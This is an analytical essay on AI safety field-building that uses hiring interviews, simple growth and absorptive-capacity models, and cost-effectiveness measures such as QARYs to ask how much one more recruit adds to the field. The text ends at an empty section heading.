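Whom the field needs most depends on the people it already has, so even a perfect measure of ability would not settle the question. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) conducted 31 interviews on behalf of MATS with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results, usually within an existing research agenda. Connectors link theory with experiments and propose new agendas. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful for managing people and projects or explaining the work to others.

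| Who was hiring or funding | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

A small organisation often exists to pursue one connector's ideas, so it needs people to carry them out and has little use for a second connector. As it approaches 20 staff, management takes more of the founders' time, and an amplifier becomes more valuable. The same recruit could therefore be worth a lot to one organisation and almost nothing to another of a different size.

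Connectors differ most in value. Inexperienced ones tend to contribute little, while the best can change the direction of the whole field. Good connectors are also the hardest to recognise early. Most interviewees who discussed the problem trusted only long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks, to identify them. Iterators are easier to judge because they have usually proved themselves elsewhere as engineers or researchers. An employer that wants a safe choice will therefore prefer an iterator, even if the field would gain more on average from taking a chance on several possible connectors.

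In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Employers still wanted iterators, and demand for amplifiers was growing. Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more routine experimental work. MATS had not formally checked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up, so the new forecasts have no track record.

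### Why employers reject promising beginners

Teichman concluded that the main bottleneck for technical organisations was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse. Organisations therefore look for people who can work almost independently from the start, and turn away many who would do well with help.

When supervision is scarce, a bad hire takes up time that supervisors could have spent on someone else, so employers rely on people who have already worked with the candidate. A recommendation from a well-known safety researcher counts for more than grades, an interview or even publications. One interviewee complained that every professor calls their students brilliant. Fellowships help by letting a mentor watch someone for months, though some employers thought three months was too short to tell whether a researcher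 could do well without close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people but would produce less research.

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed about three years of public material on hiring and found similar shortages. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. If the typical fellowship lasts ten weeks, as MATS does, their combined work is equivalent to that of 380 to 480 full-time researchers over a year. Fellows need supervision during the fellowship, and those who find jobs in the field will need more of it afterwards.

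According to data that Żurek had not yet published, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Such rates exaggerate how hard it is to enter the field, because the same person may apply to several programmes. MATS seems to be less selective. *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of the same unsigned MATS analysis, gives 126 offers for 2,203 applications in summer 2026, or 5.7%.

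The jobs that Żurek describes as hard to fill include research management, senior operations, field-building and grantmaking. A research manager need not be an outstanding researcher, and a good head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. There are perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. Together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and they don't have time to consider every promising project. The fellowships mostly select for research skills, so they supply few people for these jobs.

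Żurek acknowledges that she had been in the field for four months, relied heavily on material from MATS and from grantmakers at one large foundation, and found almost nothing recent on policy organisations. The evidence for some of the shortages comes from anecdotes or unpublished interviews. MATS trains researchers, so it has a stake in how people see the field's needs. Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

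### A model of absorptive capacity

Absorptive capacity is the number of newcomers a field can supervise, employ and use well at one time. A simple model shows how strongly it can affect marginal value. Suppose a field has 100 seniors, who can each supervise three juniors. In a year a senior produces 1 unit of progress, a supervised junior 0.5 and an unsupervised junior 0.1, so

output = seniors + 0.5 × supervised juniors + 0.1 × unsupervised juniors.

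These values are assumptions. Three juniors per senior is close to the ratio at MATS in the winter of 2023–24, when it had 20 mentors for 63 fellows.

| Juniors | Without a supervisor | Output | Added by one more junior | Added by one more senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 0 | 250 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 200 | 270 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

With 200 juniors, the seniors have room to supervise 100 more, so one more junior adds 0.5 and one more senior adds 1, their own research. With 500 juniors, 200 already lack a supervisor, so one more adds only 0.1. One more senior adds 1 directly and raises three juniors from 0.1 to 0.5, for a total of 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2. A senior is thus worth twice as much as a junior in the first field and 22 times as much in the second, although neither person's ability has changed. The last 200 juniors in the second field add 20 units in total,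 less than ten more seniors would add.

The model also helps explain the selective hiring, because an employer without spare supervision will judge juniors by what they can do alone. To that employer, a candidate who would produce 0.4 without help is worth four ordinary ones, even if each would produce 0.5 with a supervisor. The model also gives a reason to hire research managers. Someone who supervises three juniors but does no research adds nothing to the first field but 1.2 units to the second, more than a senior who does research but refuses to supervise.

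The strict limit of three juniors per senior is unrealistic. The 100 seniors could supervise all 500 juniors, five each, and the field would produce more than it does with 200 unsupervised as long as each junior still produced more than 0.34 units. Supervision also takes time. If supervising each junior reduces the senior's own research by 0.1 units, one more senior adds 1.9 units to the crowded field instead of 2.2, and one more junior adds 0.4 units instead of 0.5 to the field with room. If the reduction is more than 0.4 units, supervision lowers the field's output that year, though it may still raise output later by producing more seniors.

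In the crowded field, an organisation that hires a senior from another safety group gains 2.2 units, but the other group loses the same amount. The field as a whole gains only if the new senior comes from outside it or is a former junior who has learned to work independently. Promoting one of the 500 juniors would add 2.1 units a year rather than 2.2, because the field would have one junior fewer.

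### Too few people or too few posts?

The same evidence may instead show that the field has enough capable people but too few organisations and paid posts. In the 2024 interviews, the smallest organisations were mostly short of money, and funders of independent research thought they had plenty of talented applicants. In 2025, internal headcount rules stopped some large organisations from growing even though they had the capacity. Job openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, according to anecdotes that Żurek collected. Employers consider almost none of them suitable, perhaps partly because they have a narrow idea of who is suitable. Żurek also wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the community, but one reader pointed to the environmental, labour and religious movements, which have employed organisers for decades.

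If the number of posts limits the field, one more junior displaces another, and the way to grow the field is to fund vacancies or found organisations. But someone has to lead the new organisations. In the model's crowded field, 2.2 units a year are lost when a senior gives up research and supervision to become a founder or grantmaker. If their work brings in two seniors from outside who would not otherwise have joined, those two add 4.4 units a year, which more than makes up the loss. If it pays only for more unsupervised juniors, it takes 22 of them to make up the loss.

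Some of the evidence fits neither reading well. Żurek reports that several fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, although thousands apply. A lack of posts can't explain why funded places stay empty. The selectors may have been right that nobody else was good enough, or they may have been too strict, which is plausible given their poor record at ranking people. MATS seems to be responding to both kinds of shortage. In 2026, it went to three cohorts a year, which will produce more juniors, and added a track for founders and field-builders.

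The field is most likely short of senior people and of supervised junior posts. Employers could test this with records they already have. For each funded vacancy, they could publish how long it stayed open, whether the new hire came from another safety organisation, and how many of the rejected finalists they would have hired if they had had more posts. Senior vacancies that stay open for months despite good pay would suggest a shortage of people, while junior vacancies that fill within weeks and leave several acceptable finalists would suggest a shortage of posts or supervisors.

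A funder could test whether a shortage of funded posts is limiting the field by comparing organisations that narrowly won a grant with others that narrowly missed one. If the winners hire finalists they had previously rejected and those people do good work, posts were the constraint. If the winners leave the new posts empty or recruit from each other, the constraint was something other than money.

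Fellowships could run a cleaner test by randomly assigning two fellows to some willing mentors and four to others, then having people who don't know the group sizes assess the fellows' work a year later. If fellows in the larger groups did as well, and the mentors' own research did not suffer, supervisors could take on more fellows than the interviews suggest.

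## Does recruiting one person now make the field larger in the end?

A recruit can bring other people into a field, who may bring in others, so one person who joins today could account for dozens of researchers in twenty years. But those people might have joined a little later anyway, in which case the recruit has only made the field grow sooner.

### The haste consideration

The optimistic view comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. In *The haste consideration* (2012), Matt Wage compares two ways of spending a life. In one, you do nothing useful for two years and then spend the rest of your career improving the world. In the other, you spend two years persuading someone at least as able as you to take up such a career, and then do nothing useful yourself. Wage assumes this person would otherwise have done no such work.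 Your recruit therefore achieves at least as much as you would have, so two years of recruiting are worth at least as much as the rest of your career.

Many people object that in the first life you might have gone on to recruit ten others. Wage answers that a recruit who is at least as good as you would recruit ten people too. He concludes that anyone choosing a career should pay special attention to the next few years, and should count several years of study with no useful work as a major drawback.

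The answer is correct by definition, but the definition requires a recruit who starts two years later to have the same opportunities as you, including the same supply of people still willing to join. Wage thought that most people could find such a recruit in less than two years if they were strategic. If everyone in a field of 1,000 kept recruiting at a rate of one person every two years, and every recruit did the same, the field would double every two years, or grow by 41% a year. It would have 32,000 people after ten years, more than the number of authors at NeurIPS in 2025, and over a million after twenty.

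### Why the growth slows down

In *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, Brian Tomasik argues that growth of this kind always levels off, which makes an early start much less valuable. In his example, something grows from 1 to 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46, then stays at 50 for the rest of the 23 periods. The sizes add up to 884. If growth starts one period ahead, at 2, they add up to 933, a gain of only 5.5%. Someone who saw only the first few periods would have expected the head start to nearly double the total.

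Tomasik also asks whether earlier activists should have believed the haste consideration. If a movement grew by 50% a year, the argument would imply that a year of work in 1975 was worth 58 times as much as a year in 1985, and more than 190,000 times as much as a year in 2005. That might be true of the work of Peter Singer, the philosopher who helped found the modern animal-rights movement, but Tomasik suspects that some such movement would have emerged without him, perhaps a few years later. Most movements also shrink eventually, because they win or because people lose interest, so a head start may only make the peak and decline come sooner.

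Nine years after Wage's essay, Ryan Carey wrote in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* that nobody in effective altruism seemed to believe Wage's argument any more. The movement had grown by more than 50% a year around 2010, but by only about 10% a year between 2018 and 2020. Carey attributes the slowdown to ideas having reached most of the people open to them, and had noticed similar patterns in AI safety.

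He also found that recruiting gets harder for each person over time. Your best friends are much easier to recruit than your other friends, and recruiting gets harder again after you leave university. This alone could end exponential growth, even with millions of willing people left. Suppose a field starts with 1,000 new members, and every member, including later recruits, recruits one person in their first two years and nobody afterwards. Then 1,000 people join every two years, and after ten years the field has 6,000 members. If everyone had kept recruiting one person every two years, it would have 32,000. Carey's rough advice to some students is to spend the equivalent of one full-time month on recruiting, and to others a full year.

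### Recruits who don't change course

Carey gives another reason to recruit less. Recruits may keep doing what they joined to do, even after the recruiter has decided that something else matters more. He writes that when leaders of effective altruism changed their priorities, members complained that the new message did not represent them.

A commenter called AGB replied that changing priorities are a reason to recruit more. In AGB's example, someone in 2015 can spend a year either working on cause P or recruiting for the broader movement, and expects the recruiting to produce two years of other people's work. By 2020 this person has moved to cause Q, which they consider ten times as valuable, but only 25% of the recruits have moved too. The recruiting has therefore produced six months of work on Q. That is worth five years on P, so recruiting did five times as much good as direct work, rather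 than twice as much. AGB leaves out the other recruits' 1.5 years on P for simplicity, but including them raises the total to 6.5 years. Even without them, recruiting does more good than direct work as long as more than 5% of recruits move to Q.

Carey said this had changed his view considerably, but he still thought recruitment was a poor way to deal with uncertainty. In his experience, few people follow, and those who stay behind may quarrel with those who move. Recruiting also hardens the recruiter's opinions and takes time they could have spent thinking.

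AGB's arithmetic is right, but the example assumes that the recruiter discovers Q as quickly as they would have through direct work. A year spent on P instead of Q produces nine fewer units, where one unit is a year's work on P. Recruiting is 5.5 units better than direct work in the example, so it loses that advantage if it delays the recruiter's own switch to Q by a little over seven months. A researcher who is still working out which problems matter therefore has more reason to put off recruiting than one who has a settled view.

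### Three models of growth

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, nobody ever leaves, and one extra person joins today. How much that person adds to the field's eventual size depends on why the field grows. The values in all three models here are assumptions.

In the simplest model, outside causes such as news about AI or government grants bring in new people, and the field's current size doesn't affect how many join. So an extra recruit adds only their own work, which is 5 researcher-years in five years and 10 in ten.

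If members do all the recruiting, each at a constant rate r, the field grows exponentially. After t years, the recruit and everyone who joined because of them number e^(rt). Over T years they add

extra researcher-years = (e^(rT) − 1) / r.

With r at 0.2, the field grows by 22% a year, and the recruit adds 8.6 researcher-years in five years and 31.9 in ten.

The logistic model also has members recruiting, but they gradually run out of people or places:

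growth per year = r × N × (1 − N/K)

K is the size at which the field stops growing. While N is far below K, growth is nearly exponential. With r at 0.2 and K at 10,000, a field of 1,000 people initially grows by 180 people a year.

| Why the field grows | Researcher-years added in 5 years | In 10 years | With no deadline | Effect on final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside causes | 5.0 | 10.0 | one more every year | one person |
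| Members recruit, no ceiling | 8.6 | 31.9 | no limit | no limit |
| Members recruit, ceiling of 10,000 | 7.3 | 19.5 | 50 | none |

The logistic figures arise because one extra recruit puts the field about two days ahead on the same growth curve. In this model, growth depends only on the field's present size, so a field of 1,001 is where a field of 1,000 will be when it gains its next member. At 180 people a year, that takes 1/180 of a year, or about two days.

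Being two days ahead means skipping two days at the start, when the field has about 1,000 people, and gaining two days at the end, when it has N(T). The recruit therefore adds

extra researcher-years = (N(T) − N) / (r × N × (1 − N/K)).

On this curve the field has 2,320 people after five years and 4,509 after ten, which gives 1,320/180 = 7.3 and 3,509/180 = 19.5. With no deadline, N(T) approaches K. The factor (1 − N/K) then cancels, leaving

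K / (r × N) = 10,000 / (0.2 × 1,000) = 50.

The extra recruit does not change the field's final size, because they and the people they bring in take places that others would have filled later. The number of extra people in the field rises from 1 to about 2.8 after eleven years, when growth is fastest, and then falls towards zero.

In *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), Cotton-Barratt derived the same result for any movement with a fixed final size. The benefit is the time gained multiplied by the difference between the final and current sizes. This also explains why Tomasik's figures, 933 and 884, differ by 49, which is one period gained multiplied by 50 − 1. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a movement of 10,000 people gains 10 a day and will eventually reach 100,000. Ten extra recruits advance it by a day, which is worth 90,000 days of work, or about 25 years per recruit. Each recruit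 is worth about 2.5 years if the movement will only reach 20,000, and about 2,500 years if it will reach 10 million.

These totals are too high if the recruit was already close to joining. A programme shifts the whole curve only if it also brings the next people in line two days closer to joining, and persuading someone who was almost a member doesn't do that. Cotton-Barratt suggests dividing the estimate by up to ten in such cases, which would reduce the 50 researcher-years to as few as 5.

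The total of 50 doesn't show that members do the recruiting, either. Suppose that 9,000 people would make good researchers and that, each year, news about AI draws in 2% of those who have not yet joined. The field again starts out growing by 180 a year, and an extra recruit again adds 50 researcher-years in the end, because they would otherwise have waited an average of 50 years to join. But the recruit adds only 9 of those researcher-years in the first ten years, compared with 19.5 when members recruit.

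### Deadlines and diminishing returns

The models differ little over short periods. Over two years, the extra recruit adds 2 researcher-years if growth comes from outside, 2.3 if it is logistic and 2.5 if it is exponential. Someone who expects AI safety research to matter only for the next two years can largely ignore the dispute about how fields grow.

A deadline further off can restore much of the case for haste. Tomasik considers the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work. If AGI locks in certain values, the support a movement has gathered by then is what counts. In his series, a deadline after five periods would raise the gain from 5.5% to 82%, because a head start would increase the total at that point from 28 to 51. If the movement had already levelled off by the deadline, an early start would matter much less.

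A short deadline also makes training time more important. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at the foundation Coefficient Giving, led to a debate about this on LessWrong. One reader who expected AI to overtake human experts in 2028 guessed that half of the people starting in the next year would never catch up with AI systems' research ability. Bergal argues that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. That would leave new people time for their own work, but hardly any for their recruits' recruits to contribute.

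If returns diminish, researcher-years also lose value as a field grows. In a 2017 foreword to his article, Cotton-Barratt says he left out the effort of coordinating a larger movement, and that the ideal community may include most of the people very well placed to contribute and few others. With β at 0.7, the logistic recruit's 19.5 researcher-years over ten years are worth 14.8 from a marginal researcher today, and the eventual 50 researcher-years are worth 31.8. The loss is larger over the long run because most of the extra people arrive when the field is already big.

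### What could raise the ceiling

A recruit makes the field permanently larger if they raise the limit on its eventual size. Cotton-Barratt illustrates the effect of changing that limit with a stunt that attracts 300 people to a movement of 10,000 but puts off 1% of those who might have joined. The movement gains 10 people a day and would eventually have reached a million. The stunt brings in more than 1% of the present membership, which is only 100 people, but it leaves the movement 10,000 people smaller in the end. Within twenty years of levelling off, the movement has lost more than twice as much work as the stunt created.

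Small changes in attitude could have large effects, because only people who are far more enthusiastic than average join a new movement. In a population of about a billion with normally distributed attitudes, 72,000 people are at least 3.8 standard deviations above average. If 3.7 standard deviations is enough to join, another 35,000 people qualify, an increase of almost half.

Whether such changes matter for AI safety depends heavily on how much time the field has. In the logistic example, raising the ceiling by 1%, from 10,000 to 10,100, adds about 6 researcher-years in the first five years, less than one extra recruit would. Over ten years it adds about 52, less than three extra recruits would. But once the field is near its ceiling, the same change adds 1,000 researcher-years every decade.

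The ceiling is the number of suitable people or the number of posts for them, whichever is smaller. Suppose 10,000 people would make good AI safety researchers but there is money for only 3,000 posts. The ceiling is then 3,000, and an early recruit's eventual contribution falls from 50 researcher-years to 15. Persuading more people to want the work would not make the field larger in the end. A new funder would raise this ceiling, and so would a recruit who founded an organisation with money from outside the field.

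Some programmes add positions as well as people. The Tarbell Fellowship teaches writers the basics of AI journalism and pays them a stipend while they work in newsrooms, so they don't have to compete for existing research posts. A professor who takes up safety can also add positions by offering doctoral places that a university pays for. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought that a lack of credible work was limiting interest in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), so he considered good research one of the best ways to attract more people. Good research probably matters less for recruitment now that major conferences accept hundreds of safety papers a year, although it may still matter in disciplines that have taken little interest in the subject.

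Recruiting could make the field smaller in the end if bad first impressions drive people away for good. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that few people give up on AI safety after one bad impression, and that even a mediocre introduction often makes people curious. But it acknowledges that people who never get involved are hard to survey, and that the most capable may be the easiest to discourage because they have high standards and good alternatives. Field-builders later meet mostly people who were not put off, so their experience is weak evidence of how often bad impressions drive people away.

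### The case for field-building

80,000 Hours considers field-building one of the most important careers for reducing catastrophic risk from AI. In 2017, only a few dozen people worked on such risks full-time. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth since then to public interest in AI, but believes the field would be much smaller without deliberate recruiting and training.

Its main example is BlueDot Impact, an organisation with seven staff that runs courses on AI safety. More than 7,000 people have taken part, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those 1,000 people 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot accounts for about 100 careers, or 14 per current staff member. 80,000 Hours chose the 10% as a cautious assumption. The figure of 1,000 is also surprisingly high, given that the whole field had about 1,100 FTEs in September 2025. Either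 the field is considerably larger than that count, or BlueDot defines AI safety jobs more broadly.

Even if the figure of 100 careers is correct, how much larger the field ends up depends on how it grows. If growth comes from outside, the field will eventually have 100 more people. On the logistic curve, adding 100 people to a field of 1,000 would bring its growth forward by about half a year and leave its final size unchanged.

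The strongest part of the argument is that field-building organisations can't find staff. IAPS, an AI policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship but only a few from qualified people for a job helping to run it. Two other organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that only about 300 of the people in fellowships in 2026 will train for anything other than research. If a programme has money and good applicants but nobody to run it, one more field-builder could make a large difference.

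Bergal goes further and thinks that many of the people whom the larger safety organisations are now hiring would achieve more by founding a field-building organisation or joining one early. But her team funds field-building and has funded 80,000 Hours, which is a field-building organisation, so both have a stake in the conclusion. Bergal acknowledges that she has no rigorous way to compare field-building with direct work.

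### Which model fits AI safety?

The best evidence that members bring in others is a 2023 survey by Bergal's team. The team asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, which four influences had mattered most to their careers. Of 329 respondents, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Overall, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

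A recruit who goes on to help run a fellowship can bring in hundreds of others. Ryan Kidd took part in the pilot of MATS, the mentoring fellowship, then sent one of its organisers a document on how to improve it. He joined the organisers and has helped lead MATS since late 2022. But Bergal picked people she considered successful, and most researchers do not go on to run a fellowship.

The survey also doesn't show that recruitment grows in proportion to the number of members. Coefficient Giving's field-building team gave more than $150 million in 2025. If that money determines how many students the programmes reach, an additional interpretability researcher won't increase the number much, even though other members of the field run the programmes. This argument doesn't apply to an additional programme director.

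Public events have clearly helped the field grow too. The rise of chatbots created interest in every aspect of AI, governments founded institutes, and academics began to write safety papers. Most safety papers at the 2026 conferences had no known link to the dedicated organisations, programmes or funders. Some of their authors may have read dedicated researchers' work, but members of the field probably didn't recruit most of these authors directly.

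A slowdown in growth is a poor guide to how large a field can become. If a movement follows a logistic curve and started far below its ceiling, a fall in growth from 50% to 10% means that it has reached about 80% of its final size. Carey's comparison with effective altruism might therefore suggest that AI safety was close to its ceiling when he wrote. But AI safety organisations have since grown by an estimated 17 to 40% a year. Perhaps the field was never near its ceiling, or perhaps public interest and new funding raised the ceiling.

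The field most plausibly grows through a mixture of outside causes and recruitment by members. If members account for half of the growth in the exponential example, r falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and an extra recruit adds 6.5 researcher-years in five years and 17.2 in ten. For a typical researcher, a reasonable estimate seems to lie between those figures and the 5 and 10 researcher-years of the outside-driven model, before allowing for departures or displacement. The numbers could be several times higher for someone who runs a good programme or brings in a new funder.

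Thousands of people apply for fellowships, so the field has not run out of people who want to join, but it may be short of posts and supervisors. A recruit who adds neither will probably have little effect on the field's final size. New money could change that quickly by funding more posts, which people who had already trained could fill. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible, though far from guaranteed, that a stock-market flotation of Anthropic will lead to a surge of donations.

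### What data would separate the models?

Headcounts alone aren't enough to tell whether growth is exponential or logistic, or whether recruitment is causing it. After five years, the exponential example has 2,718 people and the logistic one 2,320, a difference of 17%, which is smaller than the uncertainty about how many people work in AI safety today. Outside causes, such as grants or news coverage, could also produce either curve if they increased at the right speed.

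A funder could learn more by holding a lottery among universities that asked for help, supporting student groups only at the winners, and then counting how many students from each university entered the field. If members recruit others and the field has plenty of room, the gap between funded and unfunded universities should widen every year, even among students who arrive after the funding ends. If outside factors drive the field's growth, those later students should enter at the same rate from both. If the groups only reach people who would have joined eventually, the gap should open and then close as the unfunded universities catch up.

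Recruits move between cities and employers, so a comparison of universities would miss some of the people they bring in. Researchers could find these people by surveying everyone who enters the field about who first introduced them to it, when, and what they would have done otherwise. For r to be 0.2, every five members must bring in about one person a year who would not have come without them. The survey should also record how long each recruiter had been in the field, since Carey found that his later recruiting made less difference than his earlier recruiting.

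Application records could show how much public events matter. If applications rise after a famous product launch by as much in countries with no AI safety groups as in those with many, outside causes probably explain the rise. To test whether the supply of potential recruits is running out, a programme could repeat the same outreach at the same universities for several years and see whether fewer strong newcomers respond. It would also need to record how many good applicants it rejected for lack of places, because a full programme will stop growing even if many suitable people remain.

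## How should the years of a recruit's career be counted?

In the growth models, nobody leaves the field, so one extra recruit supplies ten researcher-years over ten years even without bringing in anyone else. Real recruits need training, some quit, and some would have joined anyway. Allowing for this can reduce the ten researcher-years to fewer than two.

### From one recruit to researcher-years

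Suppose that 10% of the people still in the field leave at the end of each year, and that the recruit can do useful work from the first day. They certainly work the first year, have a 90% chance of working the second, an 81% chance of working the third, and so on. Over ten years the expected total is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ = (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1 = 6.5 researcher-years.

If the recruit would have entered two years later anyway, they would have had eight years instead of ten and supplied 5.7 researcher-years, so recruiting them adds only 0.8. The early start produces 1.9 researcher-years in the first two years, but some of that gain is lost later because there is a 19% chance that the early entrant has left by the third year, when the late entrant starts. This assumes that the risk of leaving begins on entry. If people also lose interest at 10% a year while they wait, the gain is the full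 1.9.

Usually nobody knows what the recruit would have done. If late entry and never entering are equally likely, the expected gain is halfway between 0.8 and 6.5, or 3.7. If half of that work is in posts that equally good people would have filled, and those people leave the field as a result, the gain falls to 1.8. In general,

gain = (1 − d) × (W_now − p × W_late)

where W_now and W_late are the researcher-years supplied after early and late entry, p is the chance that the recruit would have come late rather than never, and d is the share lost to displacement.

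If a recruit spends a year training and produces no useful research in that time, the 6.5 falls to 5.5. The 0.8 doesn't change, because the late entrant would have needed the same year of training. The final figure becomes 1.6 instead of 1.8.

The recruit also gives up other work. If a year of that work was worth 30% as much as a year of safety research, each researcher-year gained is worth only 0.7, and the 1.8 becomes 1.3. The loss is smaller if someone equally good takes over the recruit's old job. If the old job did harm, for instance by making dangerous AI systems arrive sooner, giving it up would add to the gain.

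Finally, a year of research may be worth more now than later. In the right-hand column below, each year is worth 20% less than the one before.

| | All years equal | Each year worth 20% less |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit's own work over ten years | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Gain if they would have come two years later | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Gain if late entry and never entering are equally likely | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| The same, if half displaces an equally good person | 1.8 | 1.2 |

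Discounting roughly halves the value of a whole career but raises the value of starting one sooner, because the years gained at the start are discounted less than the years lost to earlier departure. A funder who thinks that research is urgent should therefore worry less that its recruits would have joined later anyway. These figures exclude anyone the recruit later brings into the field, and converting the figures into progress still requires an estimate of what a researcher-year adds at the field's present size.

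### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a set of models that carry out this kind of accounting for real programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, at the peak of their productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them). For each participant, the model calculates

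QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

over the next 60 years, with and without the programme. The difference is the benefit. Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of someone's work compared with an hour of a research scientist's. The Center set it at 10 for professors and 0.1 for engineers and doctoral students.

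In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme takes ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do start after two years and work until year 60 on adversarial robustness rather than on something irrelevant to safety. Each undergraduate therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme adds 11.6, or 58 per million dollars. The full model was applied to four student programmes and two grants to individual researchers.

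| | Cost | QARYs before allowing for productivity, departures and time | QARYs afterwards | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 3,100 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 340 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 980 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 900 | 17 | 340 |
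| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | not given | 84 | 170 |
| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | not given | 8.7 | 35 |

Productivity, departures and discounting together reduce the student programmes' benefits by a factor of 20 to 70. Discounting alone accounts for much of this reduction. At 20% a year, the 58-year career in the simple example is worth 2.9 present years. If a student starts research in eight years, after a doctorate, their whole career is worth about three quarters of a present year.

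The Center's main reason for the 20% discount is that early researchers have more influence on a growing subfield. It suggests that mechanistic interpretability might now have 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. But that lead lasts only while growth continues. On the logistic curve, it shrinks to nothing as the field approaches its eventual size, so an argument about the first few years of a subfield is weak support for applying the same discount every year for six decades. Others think that the most useful research will need more advanced models, which would make later years worth more. If each year were worth 20% more than the last, a research year eight years from now would be worth 4.3 times as much as one today, whereas under the Center's discount it would be worth a sixth as much.

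The discount changes the student programmes' benefits far more than their ranking, since most of them produce researchers at about the same time. The student group is the exception, because it includes doctoral students who start soon. It comes first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

The relevance of the research matters even more. The Center treats research on trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Estimates of a programme's benefit can differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about which topics matter. Because relevance multiplies the other factors, a funder with no firm view about what participants should study gains little from a precise estimate of how many become scientists.

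Several readers could not see how funding one scientist for one year produced 84 research years. In the model, the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant, which gives 100 research years before small deductions for time and productivity. One reader looked for the tenfold ability in the published code and found every ability setting equal to one, and nobody in the thread replied to this.

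The Center's models of events for professionals gave still larger estimates. A $5,200 social event at NeurIPS was estimated to produce 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per million dollars, which is 170 times the figure for funding a scientist. The model assumes that the event shifts the attendees' research very slightly towards safety for many years, and some attendees are professors, whose time counts ten times as much. A reader who ran the code calculated that this meant about half a research year per attendee and asked where the number came from. Assuming no lasting shift would reduce the estimated benefit to almost nothing.

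The Center calls the models a starting point and says that most inputs came from "a short moment of thought". It also acknowledges that it had not discussed the Atlas figures with that programme's main organisers. The formula has no term for displacement. This omission may not matter when a participant becomes a professor in a post that would otherwise have gone to someone outside safety, but it matters a great deal when they take one of the few junior posts at a safety organisation.

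### Counting changes of career

QARYs are forecasts. 80,000 Hours has long tried to measure what its career advice had already changed, and has replaced its measure several times.

In an early attempt to count years directly, 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* looked at 107 people who had changed their plans and estimated that they would put at least 85 years of labour into different work over the next four years. The organisation had spent 13 years of staff labour plus £147,000, enough to pay for about five more years. To make up for this, the advice needed to make the redirected work only about 20% more valuable. Stopping the count after four years was cautious, but the organisation still had to judge how much better the new careers were.

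80,000 Hours later tracked the number of "significant plan changes" each month. Its *New definition of a significant plan change* describes total impact as that number multiplied by the average value of a change. It assessed the average value only every year or two, including whether the changes were improvements and whether another group would have caused them anyway. The monthly number was easy to follow, but it could rise while the average value fell.

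A weighted version counted a change rated 10 as equal to ten changes rated 1. One critic objected that this measure gave credit when people changed their intended career, even if few of them would succeed. This objection is serious in a field where thousands apply for a few places. If 100 people decide to become safety researchers and ten find posts, counting decisions overstates the number of careers tenfold.

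In 2019, 80,000 Hours moved to two other measures. The first, "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years", resembles the QARY but relies on detailed case studies of individuals. A former head of the organisation's impact evaluation said that these lag by years, take hundreds of hours and depend on judgements that vary between assessors and even for the same assessor over time. The second counts people who took a different job or graduate course and thought there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. For its November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours (2021) tracked 188 of these, along with 11 net new "top plan changes". It lowered its best guess of plan changes per full-time equivalent in 2018–2019 by 20%, and raised its guess for 2016–2017.

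The 30% threshold makes it hard to convert the simple count into careers. In the organisation's 2022 user survey, 266 people met the criteria. If each was exactly at the threshold, only about 80 of the changes would not have happened otherwise, and some of those were in areas other than AI. The count also doesn't distinguish advice that changed a whole career from advice that changed only its starting date. In the ten-year example, the first counts for 6.5 researcher-years and the second for 0.8.

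### When does a year of work matter most?

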